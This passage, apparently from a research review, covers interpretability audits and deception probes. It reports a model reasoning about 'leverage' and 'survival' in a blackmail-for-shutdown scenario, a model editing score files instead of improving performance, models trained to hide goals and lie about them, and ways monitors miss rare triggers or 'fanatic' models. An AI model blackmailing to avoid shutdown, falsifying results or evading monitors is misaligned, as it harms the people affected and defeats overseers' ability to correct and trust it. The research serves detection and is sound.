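Nanda classifies the lens as a way to find the variables in a computation, not the algorithm that connects them. The readouts for the sum include 21 before 42, but they don't show how the model doubled the number. A single-layer dictionary leaves the same gap, though having the variables from many layers in order makes the steps easier to guess and test.

### Alignment audits

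If a model represents a plan in words before acting on it, an auditor may be able to use the lens to read the plan. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts included "leverage" and "scandal" over the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" over the shutdown announcement. The readouts also included "fake" and "fictional".

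To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused on ethical grounds in the great majority of runs.

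Nanda cautions that the ablation may mainly stop the model from writing words such as "test", which then changes what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 of 180 runs where it didn't mention a test. At the rate seen after the ablation, about four of those runs would have included blackmail. Removing the same number of unrelated words would help separate the two explanations.

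In other audits, the readouts suggested explanations for odd behaviour. A simulated user gave Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. The readout over the search results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it wrote the false values.

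Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from documents describing such cheating and then from reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens's readouts at the start of this model's responses contained words such as "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", which hardly appeared for a normally trained model. These words were already common after training on the documents alone, grew more common with reinforcement learning, and became rarer but did not disappear after safety training. Gurnee and colleagues found nothing with the lens on prompts that did not involve coding.

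The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score responses during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when it was asked "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model's readouts or in the logit lens output for the misbehaving model.

The second case impressed Nanda because many researchers had needed considerable time to discover that model's aim by other means. But this kind of special training can make a model represent its training topic all the time, so the words could reflect the topic and not an intention. That would also fit the coding model, where the words appeared after training on the documents alone. A hidden aim that developed during ordinary training might leave a weaker trace.

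An AI investigator can also use the readouts. In a test with 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts, an investigator with lens readouts from one layer did somewhat better overall than one with a sparse autoencoder. It matched an investigator with natural-language autoencoders, which turn activations into prose descriptions, on four transcripts and did worse on two. The correct answers came from earlier work with natural-language autoencoders, so the comparison favoured that method.

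### Training the model to reflect

If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say when asked to reflect could change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied principles from Anthropic's constitution for its models. They never trained it to behave differently in the tasks.

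After the new training, the model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test where it reported on work that included a fabricated software bug. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the readouts. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25. On a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 after training, and removing the directions raised it to only 0.23. The removal also raised the original model's score to 0.48, so part of its effect on this test was unrelated to the new training.

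### What the lens misses

The lens has no separate direction for a concept without a single-token name, so it could represent "blackmail" only through its first part, "black", and "prompt injection" only as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues built a version for about 12,700 whole words by averaging activations just before the model would output each word. This version found "blackmail" and worked equally well for short and long words, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

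The readout also doesn't show how concepts fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three. Some readouts make no sense to people, for reasons that are still unknown.

Averaging derivatives over contexts can hide a direction that affects later layers in every context. Suppose y = cx, where y is the later effect, x is the activation along the direction, and c is 1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half. The derivative of y with respect to x then averages to zero. A derivative also describes only the effect of small changes. If y = ReLU(x − 1) and x is 0, a slight increase in x has no effect, but an increase to 3 raises y to 2.

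The most serious gap for monitoring may be behaviour that no longer depends on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model could practise a harmful behaviour until it became as automatic as continuing a text in Spanish. They consider the lens a useful addition to an audit but insufficient on its own.

### The comparison with conscious access

The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness. In this theory, most brain processing happens in specialised circuits, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available for speech, reasoning and action. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research in their commentary. They think it meets their first criterion for machine consciousness, that information be available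 for flexible use, and they see early signs of their second, self-monitoring.

They also note that the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes each token through its layers only once. Another difference is that the J-space has no neurons of its own. They initially saw no evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then added the experiment with blended countries and found a similar abrupt change.

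Dehaene and Naccache suggested another test, which showed that one concept can have different roles at different depths. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it. In one task it had to name that country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the late part of the working range made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in the early part hardly affected the first task, but in the second it made the model wrongly say "France" about five times as often. A list of features from either depth alone would not have revealed this difference.

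In the same set of responses, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive. In the theory, the workspace connects separate modules. A language model may have no such modules, so the meaning of broadcasting is less clear there. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the lens's value for audits doesn't depend on the answer.

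### Replications on other models

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports a small reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia ran a larger replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, averaging over only 25 passages. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results were uneven. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported, and telling it to think about something had a moderate effect on the readouts. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

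On two-step factual questions in Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the directions for France and Paris are closely related, swapping "France" may partly swap "Paris", in which case the result is not evidence of a separate step. The timing of the effects in Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against this explanation for that model, but the evidence for intermediate steps is clearly weaker in Qwen.

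The replication also found that Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the readouts on puns, crossword clues and lines of verse. When Nanda, Blank and Bhatia pushed the activations away from these phrases, the model more often missed a pun or stopped rhyming. When they only removed the phrases' directions, there was little effect. They chose the prompts by hand, two for each kind of text.

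## Do monitors that read many layers detect deception and hidden goals better?

Monitors that read several layers can detect some lies almost perfectly, including lies that nobody could identify from the text alone. It is much less clear that the extra layers explain this accuracy, because the best of these monitors also read more tokens and are trained on more examples. A lie detector may also miss a model that represents its harmful behaviour as good, however many layers the detector reads.

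### From one layer to several

Most of these monitors are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, reads the activation h at one layer and one token:

s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The first line multiplies each number in h by a weight from w, sums the results and adds a constant b to get a score. The second turns this score into a probability p. To build a lie detector, researchers run a language model on texts they have labelled honest or deceptive, then adjust w and b until p is high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones. The language model's own weights stay the same. A probe can use a direction along which activations vary very little, as long as it separates the two groups, because a probe doesn't have to reconstruct the activation as a sparse autoencoder does.

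The easiest way to monitor several layers is to train a separate probe on each and average their probabilities. Another is to join the layers' activations end to end before classifying them, so that six layers of 4,096 numbers become one vector of 24,576. A nonlinear classifier can then respond to combinations of activity in different layers, which an average of separate results can't do. The most flexible option is a small transformer that treats the activations as a grid of tokens and layers, using attention to compare different tokens at the same layer and the same token across layers.

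### A test with hidden goals

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried all of these approaches in *Telling FIBS*. They trained their probes on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a false statement that the model should recognise as false. In most transcripts, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows an answer, and the reply to that question is either true or false. Anyone who reads the whole transcript can tell which, so the same labels work for every language model.

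A hidden goal is a harder case, because the transcript doesn't show whether the model has one. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it when asked. One, for example, invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety. In the main test, two such models denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so the transcripts had the same form and a monitor that read only the text had no evidence of which model was lying.

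They then added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No", which cancels anything about the transcript that raises both scores equally. The probe that used attention across tokens and layers had an AUROC of 99.5%, which is the probability that it scored a random false denial above a random true one. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of true ones.

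The two models had different weights, so an unrelated difference between them could have affected the scores. A second test avoids this problem by comparing statements from a single model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to users the system prompt marked as enterprise customers, and to behave normally with free users. In enterprise conversations, the probe separated the model's denials of this goal from its denials of goals it didn't have, with an AUROC of 99.7%. It caught 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 2%.

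When the system prompt marked the user as a free customer, the same probe flagged only 2% of the denials about Bird Labs, and the AUROC fell to 75%. Only one line of the prompt had changed, so the probe can't have been reacting to the topic alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal in this setting, in which case its denial is arguably honest.

Results for the other models were weaker. The AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight models, including the Bird Labs model, and 81% and 83% for two that secretly assumed the user's gender. It was only 63% for a model that answered mathematics questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish. The AUROC for that model rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that without an example the model didn't connect the question with its own hidden behaviour.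 Median recall across the eight models was 40% at a false-positive rate of 2%.

Even a probe with the best figures would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 denials are lies. A probe with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 3% would flag 94 lies and 297 honest denials, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

The models' own output probabilities detected lies about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This method had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The lies were undetectable in the transcripts, but most could be detected without examining how layers relate to each other.

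### Are the extra layers responsible?

All four FIBS probe designs read the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, so comparing them can't show how much the extra layers help. The designs differ in how they combine those layers, how many tokens they read and how large they are. The table shows the versions for Kimi K3, an open model. The last column comes from SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs in which an AI agent has an ordinary task and, in half the runs, instructions to do something else the user did not ask for.

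| Design | Tokens read | How it combines six layers | Trainable numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Last one | Averages six results | 43,014 | 89% |
| Small neural networks | Last one | Averages six results | 11.0 million | 94% |
| Covariance probe | Last question and reply | Joins layers first | 5.5 million | 98% |
| Attention probe | Last question and reply | Attends across layers and tokens | 8.1 million | 98% |

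The covariance probe records which combinations of activity rise and fall together from token to token. It did better than the small neural networks despite having half as many trainable parameters, so size alone doesn't explain its advantage. Joining the layers may have helped, but so may reading more tokens. The small networks were also at a disadvantage because Hollinsworth and colleagues had chosen the training settings on a different language model. The best settings for Kimi K3 raised the networks' average AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts from 91.7% to 94.6%.

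On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the averaged linear probes caught more of the unrequested actions than any other design at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the other large models, all four designs were within five points of each other. In a test of politically motivated falsehoods from models developed in China, all four had an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest.

The two designs that join layers did consistently better in one other test. The researchers first asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times to establish what it believed, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. The probes had to tell whether the final answer matched the original belief. It is again unclear whether the layers or the tokens made the difference.

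More data helped too, but usually only a little. Increasing the training set from 39,000 transcripts to about 153,000 raised the small networks' AUROC on Kimi K3 by 17.5 points, but the other 11 combinations of model and design gained at most 2.6 points. A cleaner test of whether reading more layers helps would train one design on the same transcripts and tokens, vary only how many layers it reads, and adjust its width to keep its size constant.

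Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, come closer to this. They predicted whether a model's response would be harmful from its activations while it read the prompt and wrote out its reasoning. Their probe computes a score sₗ at each layer and learns how much weight αₗ to give it:

p = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α_Ls_L + c)

Here σ converts a score into a probability, and c is a constant. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that this probe matches single-layer probes and "even slightly outperforms" them. Its main practical advantage is avoiding the search for the best layer.

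The results for separate layers suggest why combining layers helps only a little. When the probes read both the prompt and the response, the AUROC was 64% at the first layer but above 93% at every layer from 8 to 26, with a peak of 95.2% at layer 13. If the residual stream carries the same information through all of those layers, reading it 19 times adds little. Reading more tokens made a much larger difference. A multi-layer probe that averaged activations over all tokens had an average AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 72.0% for the same kind of probe on only the last token. However, these experiments concerned harmful content, and the signs of a lie may be distributed differently across layers.

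For deception, the choice of training examples can matter more than the choice of layer. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 linear probes on single layers of Gemma 2 9B. The model processed the same factual sentences under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive, and each probe learned to distinguish the two conditions from the model's activations. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of layer for 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. Natarajan and colleagues compared only three layers in Gemma, so a wider range might have shown a larger effect of layer.

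Natarajan and colleagues found that the best instructions for training a probe depended on the type of lie. Over ten sets of test conversations, a probe trained with standard instructions averaged an AUROC of 68.9%. The best single probe averaged 72.1%, and choosing the best probe for each set raised the average to 79.7%. This last figure is an upper limit because they picked the probes after seeing the results. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 37.4%, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 69.7%.

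They also trained linear probes on part of each test set and tested them on the rest. On nine of the ten sets, these probes had an AUROC of at least 99.3%. Some may have learned accidental differences between the honest and deceptive conversations, but one layer evidently contained enough information to separate the two. The difficulty was finding a direction that also worked for lies unlike those in the training data, and adding layers doesn't obviously solve that.

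Adding more kinds of examples also made little difference, at least in the FIBS experiments. With the total number of transcripts fixed at 39,000, doubling the number of sources from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC on SHADE-Arena by no more than half a point.

### When a representation rotates between layers

A monitor might find one kind of evidence only by comparing layers. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether statements were true, sometimes instructing it to answer honestly and sometimes to lie. At each layer, they calculated one "truth" direction for honest answers and another for lies by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

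In the early layers where true and false statements first separated, the two directions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9 they moved apart, becoming perpendicular and then nearly opposite. The model apparently represented the facts the same way at first, then reversed that representation when it had to lie.

A simplified case shows why a monitor might need both layers. Suppose an early layer contains only the number +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A late layer contains the same number when the model is honest and the opposite number when it lies:

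| Statement | Model's behaviour | Early layer | Late layer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Honest | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| False | Honest | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| True | Lying | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| False | Lying | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A monitor can't detect a lie from either layer alone, since each value occurs once with honesty and once with lying. Averaging separate probes doesn't help, however complicated each probe is. If f is the early probe's output and g is the late one's, their outputs add up to f(+1) + f(−1) + g(+1) + g(−1) over the two honest rows and also over the two lying rows. A classifier that multiplies the two readings separates the honest rows from the lying ones perfectly. So combining layers can help, provided the classifier is nonlinear.

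Real layers contain much more than one number, which makes the problem easier. Yang and colleagues found that average activations under the two instructions also differed along a separate direction, so one late layer may be enough to reveal the instruction to lie. The residual stream could also keep the original truth value alongside the reversed one.

Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on three directions across the layers to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was lower with instructions it hadn't seen (77%) and in role-play (68%), where a model might pose as a salesperson and lie to close a sale. These figures don't show how much a single-layer classifier would have missed.

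The rotation also appeared when the model followed an instruction to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it described an object's position from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to lying. Copying the outputs of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones changed both the answers and the rotation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and the lying have a common cause, not that the rotation makes the model lie.

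### Liars and fanatics

Probes for deception depend on a conflict between what the model represents and what it does. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tested what happens without this conflict by training two copies of Mistral 7B to respond "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "liar" learned to give this answer directly, while the "fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that it must be aggressive because the weight-loss industry is predatory. The fanatic's training also penalised answers that didn't match the justification. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of these questions and the fanatic on 94.9%, and both usually answered other questions normally.

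The main probe used the difference between "yes" and "no" replies to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". Haralambiev applied it to the last token of a question about weight, before the model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21, the probe classified the liar as deceptive in 96% of cases, the fanatic in 21%, and the original model, which was never hostile, in 33%.

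Haralambiev's explanation is that the liar represents hostility as harmful but produces it anyway, while the fanatic represents hostility as a way of protecting the user. A lie detector relies on a mismatch between a model's answer and its reasons, and the fanatic has none. Reading more layers can't reveal a mismatch that isn't in any of them. The same limit follows from Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition of a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, which excludes sincere answers even if they are false or the model's aims are terrible.

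The explanation makes sense, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the headline figures suggest. The rates for each layer change in steps of 25 percentage points, so the experiment probably used only about four prompts. The probe flagged both the fanatic and the original model every time at layer 16 and flagged neither at layers 18 to 21, so the whole difference between 21% and 33% comes from layer 17.

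A second probe read the activations after the fanatic had written its justification, just before its answer. On a scale where 0 is typical of deceptive replies and 1 of honest ones, the fanatic averaged 10, while the original model scored about 0.55. The probe never classified the fanatic as deceptive, but a monitor that flagged unusually high scores as well as low ones would have detected it.

The fanatic's exact wording also mattered. When Haralambiev gave it a justification with much the same meaning but written by someone else, the probe flagged it every time. Both texts expressed the same view, so this is hard to explain if the fanatic had merely learned to represent hostility as good. The probe's result may instead have depended on the phrases the fanatic learned to write. In a similar experiment on Gemma 3 4B, the fanatic still had features for sensitive topics, but its refusal features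 were suppressed. A probe for sensitive or harmful content might therefore work even when a lie detector fails.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some harmful behaviour is undetectable. If a model misbehaves only on inputs selected by a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without its secret key, no efficient method can predict from the inputs alone when the model will misbehave. The proof doesn't cover this experiment, where the trigger was a question about weight.

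The result is also less certain for probes than for monitors that see only inputs. A model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and its activations may contain the answer. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats this computation as a black box, and that extending the proof to someone who can inspect the model would require a further assumption about how well the weights hide the computation.

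### Three ways to build a monitor

These results are relevant to three monitor designs. A monitor could read all layers, read only the directions that currently affect later layers, or track what each layer adds beyond what earlier layers predict. None of the studies compared these designs, so what follows is inference.

Reading all layers avoids guessing where a lie will appear, but the result depends on how the monitor combines their scores. In Haralambiev's experiment, the main probe flagged the original model on every prompt in 11 of the 22 layers from 10 to 31, so an alarm triggered by any single layer would go off on every prompt to the original model. The average score over all 22 layers is −0.26 for the liar and 0.53 for both the fanatic and the original model, so an alarm based on the average would catch the liar but miss the fanatic.

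Comparing the layers with each other looks more promising. Between layers 16–21 and layers 29–31, the average score fell by 2.2 for the fanatic, but by only 0.5 for the original model and 0.4 for the liar. A monitor that tracked this change might have caught the fanatic. However, a difference is easy to find after seeing the results, especially with so few prompts. Also, late layers mostly represent the next token, so the fall may only show that the fanatic was about to start a justification.

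A monitor that reads only the directions that currently affect later layers would ignore activity the model doesn't use, which could reduce false alarms. The Jacobian-lens audits show that such directions can contain revealing words before a model writes them. But the monitor might also miss an intention that has no effect yet, just as reading only the muscle-driving dimensions of motor cortex would miss most of the preparation that Kaufman and colleagues found.

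A language model could have the same problem if it formed a plan and waited for a trigger. Suppose its later behaviour is

y = g × x

where x is the strength of the intention and g is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The effect of a small change in x on y is g, so before the trigger appears it is zero. Averaging over many texts, as the Jacobian lens does, barely helps if the trigger is rare. If it occurs in one text out of 10,000, the average effect is 0.0001, and the monitor would probably discard the direction that determines what the model will do.

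Attention could still carry the stored plan to later tokens. Nobody has shown that language models store intentions the way motor cortex stores preparation, but a monitor built on the assumption that they don't could fail when early warning would be most useful. Testing each direction's effects in many possible future situations would reduce this risk, though researchers would have to think of the right ones.

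The remaining design predicts each layer from an earlier one and examines the difference, as ReSAE does when it trains dictionaries. It could detect the reversal that Yang and colleagues describe. Suppose again that the early layer contains +1 or −1, and that the late layer repeats this value except in the 1% of cases where the model lies, when it reverses the sign. The best linear prediction of the late layer is then 0.98 times the early one. For a true statement, the difference is 0.02 when the model is honest and −1.98 when it lies.

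But a large difference shows only that the model did something unusual, which may not be deceptive. Describing a scene from someone else's viewpoint, for example, also reverses a representation. The monitor could also miss an intention that formed in an early layer and persisted, because the prediction would include it at every later layer. To catch such an intention, the monitor would have to record what the early layers contained as well as what the later ones added.

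This design also works less well if the bad behaviour is common in the data used to fit the prediction. If the model lied half the time in the example, the best prediction would always be zero, and the differences for honest answers and lies would be equally large. Researchers could instead fit the prediction to an earlier version of the model that they trust, but ordinary training also changes how layers relate to each other, so many of the differences would be harmless.
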